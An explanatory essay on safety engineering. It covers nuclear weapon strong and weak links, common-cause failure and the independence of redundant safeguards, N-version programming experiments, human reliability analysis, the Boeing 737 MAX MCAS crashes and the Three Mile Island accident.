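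Under the principle of incompatibility, a strong link opens only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Goldsboro's ready/safe switch needed only 28 volts, whereas a strong link needs a particular pattern of pulses, often 24 pulses of two kinds, which allows $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, patterns. If one pulse is wrong, most strong links lock in the safe position and no later signal can open them, so an electrical fault cannot open them by producing one pattern after another. Real faults do not produce random sequences, so engineers also check that each pattern they use does not resemble signals from lightning, static electricity or damaged wiring.

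A modern weapon has two strong links in series. One responds to a signal of human intent, and the other to a signal showing that the weapon has followed the expected flight path. The pattern for the flight-path signal is often stored in the weapon's sensing system, which sends it after detecting the right sequence of conditions. An accidental drop might imitate the flight path, but it should not be able to supply the intent signal, because the weapon does not store that signal's pattern and a person has to enter it.

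The principle of inoperability deals with accidents that no barrier can survive. A hot enough fire will eventually soften any strong link. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails before the strong link does. This is often the capacitor that stores the energy for firing the detonators, made with a material that melts at a fairly low temperature. Donnell says that designers rely on basic physical properties such as melting points because these are predictable, unlike the behaviour of a charred circuit board.

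Wolfgang illustrates the idea with two locks and an ice cream bar. In the example, a fallen power line touches a warhead after a transport accident. An ordinary internal switch has already failed, but both locks hold and keep the current out. The ice cream is intact and plays no part. If a fuel fire then breaks out, the steel locks will eventually soften, but the ice cream will have melted long before, and the weapon cannot detonate without it. Engineers call this the "thermal race", in which the weak link, here the ice cream, must always lose its function before the locks lose theirs.

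Designers give the two strong links different mechanisms and patterns to make their failures independent. Drell and colleagues put the chance that a single strong link fails to isolate the warhead at less than one in a thousand over a wide range of accidents. The chance that both links fail is less than one in a million only if their failures are independent.

The method depends on an unusual property of weapons, which is that breaking one can make it safe. A weapon with a ruined capacitor stays safe from a nuclear detonation without anyone's help, unlike a shut-down reactor.

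### Slow adoption

The first weapon with the new system, a version of the B61 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the full report by Drell and colleagues for the House Armed Services Committee, found that only 52% of US weapons had the system by 1990. The rest did not meet the criteria Walske had set 22 years earlier.

Those responsible already knew about the danger. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote that the government should retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon. According to Stevens, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded mostly by delaying. A presidential task group reported in 1985 that technical fixes had been available since 1973 and found it "distressing" that modifications had not begun until 1984.

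The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. From 1974 on, experts warned that a fire during an engine-start drill might scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear detonation. The missiles stayed on alert bombers until June 1990, when Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney removed them after press reports and pressure from Congress.

Much of the delay was due to money, because refitting old weapons was expensive and the Pentagon preferred to spend on new ones that would eventually replace them. Official policy also required only "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which let the services put those requirements ahead of safety. Drell and colleagues saw no technical reason to wait, though Plummer and Greenwood later noted that the firing systems of the oldest weapons had no space for strong links. By 2012, according to Wolfgang, all modern US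 weapons followed the principles.

### Independent reviewers

Designers who have spent years on a weapon are poorly placed to notice its flaws, and the military customer wants it delivered. The laboratories therefore have a safety group with its own funding and management assess each design. Plummer and Greenwood explain that this group lists every departure from the safety principles but leaves others to decide whether the weapon is good or acceptable. In Donnell's account, the designers alone must prove that the design is safe, while everyone else challenges them.

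The 1990 panel thought the Pentagon's own reviews were too close to the services that would use the weapons. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two existing review groups, and most of their members reported to that service, so an awkward finding could harm a member's career. The panel proposed "Red Teams" to search for overlooked dangers in every weapon. No member could belong to the team developing that weapon, and the Red Team could take an unresolved dispute as high as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe, so a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

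Dissent sometimes led to design changes. Stevens formally objected to the Army's plans for the Pershing II missile, partly because launch exercises ran the countdown to one second before take-off. An Army captain, John Wagner, then solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal. The 16 years of warnings about the SRAM-A led to no such fix. Sandia's experts could identify a dangerous weapon, but they had no authority to take it out of service.

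### What the principles leave uncovered

A weak link protects a strong link only if both get hot together. In the first generation of these devices, designers did not always put the capacitor close to the strong links, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could damage a strong link before the capacitor failed. The two strong links also sometimes shared a weak link for lack of space, which made them less independent. Later designs corrected other weaknesses. For example, an accident that exposed the cables between the firing system and the detonators might have let current bypass the strong links, so engineers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory added a strong link at the detonator itself.

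The principles mainly concern stray electricity, but an impact can also set off a weapon's conventional explosive directly. The one-point criterion covers an explosion that starts in one place. When Donnell wrote in 2011, no design requirement covered explosions that start in several places at once, though designers had to evaluate the possibility. Such an explosion was a practical concern for the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads sit around its third-stage motor. If that motor exploded, fragments could strike a warhead at several points. By 1990, three-dimensional simulations had shown that some warheads were at greater risk of accidental detonation than earlier two-dimensional calculations had suggested.

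Preventing a nuclear explosion does not prevent contamination. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium without any nuclear detonation. A less sensitive explosive reduces this danger, but it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. For the Navy's Trident II missile, using it would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps 10% of the missile's range, or accepting a lower yield. The more sensitive explosive was chosen in 1983 because planners wanted the full range and thought the safety benefit of the alternative was minor.

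The Walske criteria also apply to each weapon separately. Scientists at Los Alamos worried in 1960, and again in 1975, that one accidental detonation might set off other weapons stored or carried nearby. They called the problem "POPCORN".

Deliberate misuse requires separate protection, because a unique signal guards against accidents but not against an intruder who knows how to send it. Engineers call protection against unauthorised use "use control". Its best-known device is the permissive action link, which blocks arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. The United States developed these links for weapons it had deployed overseas. Missile and bomber crews also need a code from outside. A "two-person rule" requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action by the other.

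Use control has also had gaps. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could cause a launch by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. Strong and weak links do not protect against mistakes like the one in 2007, when the Air Force accidentally moved six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base to Barksdale, where they sat unguarded for hours.

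## Independence: when two safeguards are better than one

The one-in-a-million figure for a nuclear weapon's two strong links holds only if the links fail independently. Most arguments for layered safety also depend on multiplying failure rates, and people often make them without checking that the failures are independent.

### The product rule

For any two safeguards A and B, the chance that both fail on demand is

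$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the conditional probability that B fails given that A has failed. The two failures are independent if $P(B \mid A) = P(B)$, meaning that B is no more or less likely to fail when A has failed. An engineer can multiply the two ordinary failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent.

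Suppose two safeguards, A and B, each fail once in a hundred demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in ten thousand demands. But if B fails in half of the cases where A fails, both fail together once in two hundred. Testing A and B separately would give the same results in either case, so engineers have to test them together or work out what they have in common.

Safeguards can be dependent without sharing a single part. Imagine two emergency pumps at opposite ends of a site. In mild weather each fails once in 1,000 starts, and in hard frost each fails 91 times in 1,000. One emergency in ten comes during a frost, so each pump fails 1% of the time overall. In any given weather the pumps fail independently. The chance that both fail is nevertheless

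$$0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.091^2 \approx 0.00083$$

which is about eight times the 0.0001 that multiplying the averages would give. The reason is that 91% of a pump's failures happen in frost. If one pump has failed, the day is probably cold and the other pump is probably struggling too.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one event or shared flaw disables several safeguards, as the flood did at Fukushima. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, adds that the failures must occur within a specified time, close enough together that the system may be unable to do its job. A bad batch of grease in two pumps does little harm if the first pump breaks down in March and mechanics find the cause and clean the second before it fails too.

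Engineers most often put a number on shared causes with the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability $p$, a pair in which either channel is enough fails with a probability of about

$$\beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

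With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. That is 11 times the 0.0001 expected from independent channels, even though 90% of each channel's failures are independent. Shared causes account for more than 90% of the double failures.

A third identical channel hardly helps. It shrinks the second term almost to nothing but leaves the first unchanged, so the total falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would cut the pair's failure rate to about 0.0006 without any extra channel. Under the same model, two-of-three voting with a $\beta$ of 0.1 misses about 12 real emergencies in 10,000, compared with the roughly three calculated earlier for independent channels.

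Double failures are rare, so engineers seldom have enough of them to measure beta directly. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, they answer a checklist about how they design, install and operate the equipment, then convert the score into a value of beta. The calculated reliability of a redundant system therefore depends almost entirely on an informed judgment.

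### Programs written separately by different people

Two bearings seldom break in the same hour, so engineers have some reason to expect failures from physical wear to be independent. Software doesn't wear out. If several computers run the same program and receive the same input, a flaw that makes one fail will make the others fail too, so adding more copies doesn't protect against it.

N-version programming is an attempt to get around this. Several people write separate programs from one specification, and a voting mechanism accepts the majority output. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the wing slats and flaps disconnected if its two programs disagreed for long enough. Swedish State Railways used a similar system around Gothenburg, which turned signals red when the programs disagreed. Some advocates thought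 voting would allow each version to be less reliable, and someone even suggested that hobbyist programmers could supply the software by mail order.

All of this assumed that people who work separately make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted it, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Their paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first large experiment designed to test the assumption.

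Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the specification for a simple anti-missile program that would read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

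Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used the observed failure rates $p_1, \dots, p_{27}$ to calculate how often two or more programs should fail on the same case by chance. The chance that none fails is

$$P_0 = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{27})$$

and the chance that exactly one fails is

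$$P_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{27} \frac{p_i\,P_0}{1-p_i}$$

so the chance that more than one fails is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With their failure rates this comes to about 126 cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255. By chance alone the count should vary by about 11 either way, so the result was 100.51 standard deviations too high, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. In two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

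Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Programs from the two universities shared faults, and the programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of them. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

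### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, the leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They described the work as a "casual programming process" and said a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. They also cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was an identical pair.

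In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measurement. Voting goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and faults that look unrelated in the code can cause this. The Los Angeles group had not tested for independence. As for the charge of poor quality, the average program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier Los Angeles experiment, although the inputs there may have been unusually difficult.

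A better test came from a separate set of 20 programs, which four universities wrote for NASA using methods close to those the critics recommended. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analyzed them. According to Knight and Leveson, the analysis led to the same conclusion as their own experiment. Knight worked on the analysis, but so did John Kelly, one of the critics.

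The critics were right that students writing programs of 327 to 1,004 lines are a long way from an aircraft manufacturer. Knight and Leveson limited their claims to the program they had tested, and they did not say that voting was useless. In their data, voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, an improvement of more than 15 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have reduced it to about 0.000001. The second and third versions were worth having, but a safety case that multiplied the versions' failure rates would have underestimated the combined failure rate by a factor of about 40.

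Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that when software must be extremely reliable, engineers cannot run enough tests to show that separate versions fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Using several versions has become attractive again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Versions from a single model could easily share its misconceptions, much as the students shared theirs.

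### Diversity and separation

Engineers have two main ways to make safeguards more independent. Separation keeps one event from reaching both safeguards. For example, engineers put backup generators in different buildings, run cables along different routes and give each channel its own power supply. Diversity keeps one flaw from affecting both, by using different designs, manufacturers or physical principles. Neither method replaces the other. A flood in a basement will disable both pumps there even if they are different makes, and two identical computers will run into the same software fault even if they are in separate buildings.

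The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, quotes US regulations that require designers to limit the connections between the system that controls the reactor and the system that protects it. Designers must also provide two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction that work on different principles, only one of which uses control rods. In a pressurised water reactor, the other uses neutron-absorbing boron dissolved in the cooling water, which still works if a bent guide tube stops a rod.

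Digital equipment makes independence harder. Older plants used separate hardwired circuits for separate functions, while digital systems often share processors, networks and displays. According to the NRC, most digital systems are too complex to test fully, so a design flaw can go undetected in every redundant channel until an unusual condition triggers it. The channels may then all fail when needed, or all act when they should not.

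The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, prepared by Idaho National Laboratory and published in June 2026, reviews several earlier studies. Brookhaven National Laboratory found 97 failures of digital systems in reports that US nuclear plants filed between 2005 and 2016, and judged 18 of them to be potential or confirmed common-cause failures. The Electric Power Research Institute examined 49 events in safety-related digital systems between 1987 and 2006. In 27 of these, redundant channels had the same defect, but none of those 27 involved the failure of a whole safety system. The software defect that came closest to causing such a failure was in an automatic self-test. It could have blocked the signal that starts emergency cooling, and operators would have had to start it by hand.

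The absence of a full failure is encouraging but weak evidence, because plants rarely need these systems. Staff may not even know that the shared flaw is possible. Years after installing the relays that controlled its emergency diesel generators, one plant discovered that the relays contained software.

### The US policy on digital common-cause failure

The commissioners who head the NRC approved the current policy on 25 May 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, set out its four points for the agency's staff:

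1. An applicant who wants to install a digital system must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity and show that it has identified and dealt with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure. The greater the risk, the more thorough the assessment must be.
2. The applicant must analyse each common-cause failure that it postulates, using realistic calculations of how the plant would respond, an approach based on risk estimates, or both.
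3. It must show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure does not matter much to risk. If the failure does matter and other measures are inadequate, the applicant must provide a diverse means of doing the job, either automatic or manual.
4. The main control room must have displays and controls that the same failure is unlikely to affect, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand. An applicant may propose something else if the plant is just as safe.

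The revision gave applicants more freedom to use risk estimates and to rely on measures other than diversity. The policy was still in force in 2026. In December 2025 the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) cited the policy in a proposed rule that would require designers of safety systems to address all common-cause failures. As of late August 2026, the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2026 Commission Papers* (2026) listed no decision replacing the policy.

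The rules around the policy may loosen. In February 2026, NRC staff met the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, to discuss which common-cause failures are credible enough to analyse and how to streamline approval of digital upgrades, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026). In July, the NRC proposed a much larger change, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported. It would let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria, including those on independence, within an ordinary licence application instead of requesting a separate exemption.

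Under points three and four, an operator with a separate display and a switch can serve as the diverse backup to a computer. People don't share the computer's software faults, but that alone does not make them independent of the computer or of one another.

### How one person's error affects the next

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how often people err in a task and how their errors depend on one another. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia wrote its best-known handbook in 1983, for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In THERP, an analyst breaks a job into steps, gives each step a basic error probability, and raises the probability of a later error if an earlier step has gone wrong.

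The handbook has five levels of dependence. An analyst chooses among them based on factors such as how close the two tasks are in time and space and how closely their functions are related. The formulas below give the chance of a second error after a first, where $k$ is the chance that the second person errs when the tasks are independent. The last two columns assume that a technician errs in one job out of 100 and that a checker has a basic error rate of 0.01.

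| Dependence | Chance of a second error | With $k = 0.01$ | Errors left in 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $k$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | $(1+19k)/20$ | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | $(1+6k)/7$ | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | $(1+k)/2$ | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The technician makes 100 errors in 10,000 jobs. An independent checker would catch all but one. With high dependence, the same checker misses about half, so the company pays a second salary to halve its error rate. More training for the checker would help little, since cutting $k$ from 0.01 to 0.001 would only reduce the chance of missing an error from 0.505 to 0.5005. As with the beta factor, once dependence is high, the only way to improve reliability much is to reduce the dependence.

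The percentages behind the formulas are less solid than they look. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. All five formulas fit one expression,

$$P(\text{second error} \mid \text{first error}) = a + (1-a)k$$

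where $a$ is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Low, moderate and high dependence correspond to 5%, 14.3% and 50%.

Yang and Park estimated $a$ from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. The estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list range from about 20% to 100%, so even the smallest is above the handbook's "moderate" level. The two pairs at 100% were consecutive sub-steps in the procedure. These figures are preliminary, based on 12 to 16 trials per pair, and every pair listed had at least one double failure, which pushes the estimates up. The data also cover successive actions by the same operator, rather than one person checking another.

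Errors can also make later errors less likely. For example, an operator who has just caught a slip may take extra care over the next step. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, note that probability theory allows for this kind of dependence. The THERP formulas leave it out, since none of them gives a result below $k$.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons guards against both sabotage and mistakes, and dependence affects these differently.

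Suppose one person in 10,000 with access to a weapon would be willing to misuse it. If people work in pairs and their intentions are independent, one pair in 100 million contains two such people. Two friends who share a grievance, or two subordinates of the same corrupt officer, are much more likely to both be willing. Commanders can reduce this dependence by screening people separately and changing the pairs so that would-be conspirators cannot count on working together.

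It is harder to make two people's honest mistakes independent. Two people who use the same panel and checklist and took the same course are likely to misread the same label. If the first asks "this is valve 12, isn't it?", the second hears the expected answer before checking. A junior partner may also hesitate to contradict a senior one. People sometimes take less care because someone else is checking, which is one reason the political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that more redundancy always means more safety.

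The US Department of Energy's guidance on human performance distinguishes two ways of checking. In concurrent verification, the checker watches and confirms each step before the other person acts. In independent verification, the checker comes later, alone, and determines the state of the equipment without relying on the first person's report. The later check is more independent, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake that can't be undone. For actions such as firing a missile or cutting a cable, the check has to come first, and the organisation has to accept some dependence between the two people. It can still reduce that dependence by having the checker read the label and state the valve number before the partner does.

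In 2007, the Air Force mistakenly flew nuclear-armed missiles out of Minot. Several crews handled the missiles, and each could have found the warheads, but later crews relied on earlier crews' checks. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, and those happened to be unarmed.

### When an alarm and an operator count as a safeguard

Chemical companies have a simple procedure for deciding whether they have enough safeguards, called layer of protection analysis. An analyst estimates how often something starts an accident and multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard fails on demand. Suppose that the cooling of a chemical reactor fails once in ten years. An automatic shutdown fails one time in ten, a relief valve one time in 100, and an operator responding to an alarm one time in ten:

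$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001 \text{ accidents per year}$$

The company compares the result, one accident in 100,000 years, with the risk it will tolerate. Because the calculation relies on the product rule, the analyst may count a safeguard only if it can stop the accident by itself, does not depend on whatever started the accident or on any other safeguard in the calculation, and can be tested or audited.

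An operator's response to an alarm has to meet the same conditions. The alarm needs its own sensor, separate from the one whose failure started the trouble and from those that drive the other safeguards. It has to point clearly to one problem, and the operator needs a written, practised response, working equipment to carry it out, and enough time, commonly at least ten minutes. Analysts usually assume that a response meeting all these conditions fails one time in ten. If it doesn't meet them all, they leave it out of the calculation, which makes the estimated accident rate in the example ten times higher.

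The fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 showed why an alarm needs its own sensor. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol, so the supervisors' screen showed a constant level. The alarms never sounded because they took their readings from the same gauge. This one fault defeated every safeguard except a separate switch that should have shut off the flow automatically. Workers had left that switch inoperable because they did not understand that its test lever had to be locked in position. The petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded.

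### Testing human error estimates in simulators

Analysts can check their estimates of human error by having real crews handle simulated emergencies. In the largest comparison, the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators worked through accidents in a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them.

The methods' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. Most methods could broadly separate the harder tasks from the easier ones, but they were less useful for explaining what would make a task hard, and some underestimated the chance of error on the most difficult tasks. In a later study with crews from a US plant, several teams applied each method, and teams using the same method also disagreed, so the estimates depended on the analysts as well as the method.

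These studies were too small to confirm low error rates. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence. A test of that size is far too small to support an estimate of one error in 1,000. Simulator results are better for finding conditions in which a large share of crews fail, which are the conditions that matter most when a designer relies on people as the last safeguard.

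### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

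On 29 October 2018, the left vane on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false vane reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

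Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. It classed such an event in normal flight as "major", a category too low to require a second sensor. The classification depended on the pilots recognising that the tail was moving by itself and responding within about four seconds, using the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing treated the crew as a safeguard that would almost always work, although the flight manuals did not mention MCAS.

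Boeing tested this assumption by having pilots in a simulator respond to the tail movement that MCAS would produce. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had not included the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In a real aircraft, a false reading from the vane also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crews had to work through these warnings while struggling to control the aircraft, and none of them pointed to MCAS. A message that the two vanes disagreed would have helped, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

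By the product rule, the risk of a crash was the chance of a false vane reading multiplied by the chance that the pilots would fail given that reading. Boeing's tests measured how pilots coped with a moving tail in an otherwise quiet cockpit. The faulty vane created the emergency and also made it harder to understand, so pilots were much more likely to fail than those tests suggested. Even under the milder conditions, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the outcome catastrophic, a congressional inquiry reported in 2020.

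MCAS is known to have acted on a false reading on three flights, two of which crashed. The third was the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on the evening before the first crash. Its crew eventually switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel that moved the tail. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they discredit the assumption that crews would nearly always cope.

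A chemical plant's analyst would not have counted these pilots as a layer of protection, because their warnings came from the sensor that had started the trouble, did not identify the problem, and left them seconds to respond to a system nobody had told them about.

Regulators began letting the aircraft fly again in November 2020, with new software. MCAS now compares the readings from the two vanes and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, which is a safe state because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. They also train for its failure in a simulator.

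Comparing two angle-of-attack vanes catches a fault in one of them, but not a fault that gives both the same wrong reading. In November 2014, two of the three vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the third vane, which was working, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. European regulators asked Boeing to develop another estimate of the angle for the MAX, calculated from instruments that ice on the vanes would not affect.

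## Misreading: how the displays and the operators went wrong at Three Mile Island

The most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant happened on 28 March 1979 in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a pressurised water reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators stopped an automatic system that was acting correctly, unlike the one Boeing relied on its pilots to stop.

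### The leak

Just after four in the morning, with the reactor near full power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and expanded, raising the pressure. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as its designers intended, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed at about 13 seconds, but it stuck open and reactor water began to escape through it.

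An indicator light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators mistook this commanded state for the valve's actual state. If, for example, such a valve sticks open once in 50 openings, an operator who checked the light should still have put the chance of an open valve at one in 50, because the light would have looked the same whether or not the valve had stuck.

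About two minutes in, low pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which delivered 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Over the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its water. The average loss of 320 gallons a minute was more than three times the reduced flow but less than a third of the original flow.

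The remaining water began to boil. Soon after five o'clock the main pumps started to shake because they were moving steam as well as water, and by 5:41 the operators had switched them all off. At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and one operator testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Nobody restored full injection for almost another hour, and investigators could not explain why. By then much of the core was out of the water, and part of it melted.

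The containment held nearly all the radioactive material. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra dose to the two million people nearby at about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But the damaged reactor never ran again. The Kemeny Commission found that leaving the injection on would have prevented the core damage, even with the valve stuck open. The sociologist Charles Perrow took the accident as the starting point for his theory that complex systems make some accidents unavoidable.

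### Why the operators thought the reactor had too much water

The reactor vessel had no water gauge because it was always full in normal operation and the designers had seen no need for one. Operators instead judged the amount of water in the whole system by the level in the pressuriser, and that level rose during the accident.

Babcock & Wilcox had trained the operators to fear a full pressuriser. The steam at the top of the tank works as a cushion. If water fills the tank, a condition operators call "going solid", the pressure becomes hard to control and can damage the pipes. Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that the training simulator stopped if a trainee let the pressuriser go solid. On that simulator the level and the pressure always moved in the same direction, so a high level meant plenty of water.

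A leak at the top of the pressuriser breaks this rule. As steam and water escape there, the pressure falls, and water at lower pressure boils at a lower temperature. Engineers call the gap between the water's temperature $T$ and its boiling point at the current pressure $P$ the subcooling margin:

$$\text{margin} = T_{\text{boil}}(P) - T$$

At the plant's normal pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 647°F, so water at 580°F is 67 degrees below boiling. If the pressure drops to about 1,325 pounds at the same temperature, the water boils. Steam takes up far more room than water. The pipe to the pressuriser dips and rises again like the drain under a sink, so the steam could not pass through it and instead pushed water up into the tank. The gauge therefore rose while the reactor was losing water.

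Falling pressure with a steady temperature was a clear sign of a leak, as were several other readings, but the operators had another explanation for each.

| What the operators noticed | How they understood it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The light for the relief valve showed no power to it | The valve had closed | The valve had stuck open |
| The pressuriser was filling up | The reactor had too much water | Steam was pushing water into the pressuriser |
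| The relief valve's drain pipe was too hot | The pipe always ran hot, and the valve had just opened | Reactor water was pouring through it |
| The main pumps were shaking | The pumps might break | The reactor water was turning to steam |

One emergency procedure treated a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor remembered normal readings of 200°F or slightly higher. When the pipe reached 285°F during the accident, he attributed it to leftover heat. The plant's owner had kept it running with the leak, which made signs of an open valve easy to dismiss.

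The control room made it harder for the operators to put the evidence together. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. If an operator needs five seconds to read and judge each alarm, 100 alarms take over eight minutes, and the crew had cut back the injection in less than five minutes. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point.

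In a second fault, two valves that should have been open were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that showed this, and nobody noticed the other for eight minutes. The blockage had little effect on the outcome, but it distracted the operators while they were trying to work out what was wrong.

These were latent failures, and people had known about some of them. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but had not resolved it. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the plant's owner did nothing.

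### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977 nearly the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose as the pressure fell, and the operators stopped the emergency injection. Derivan, the shift supervisor, says in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators involved agreed with the decision. After about 20 minutes he realised where the water was going, and the crew closed the backup valve. Even then they were reluctant to restart the injection, because the gauge still read high. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel survived.

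Several people saw what this meant. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a cautious memo suggesting that the company give its customers some guidance. A colleague, who still assumed that level and pressure would move together, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly given their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran the company's work on emergency cooling, sent stronger memos with new wording for the procedures. He warned that if the reactor had been at full power, the fuel might well have been exposed and damaged. According to Devanney, the proposal reached a manager who thought it raised routine issues and passed it to a subordinate, and nothing happened.

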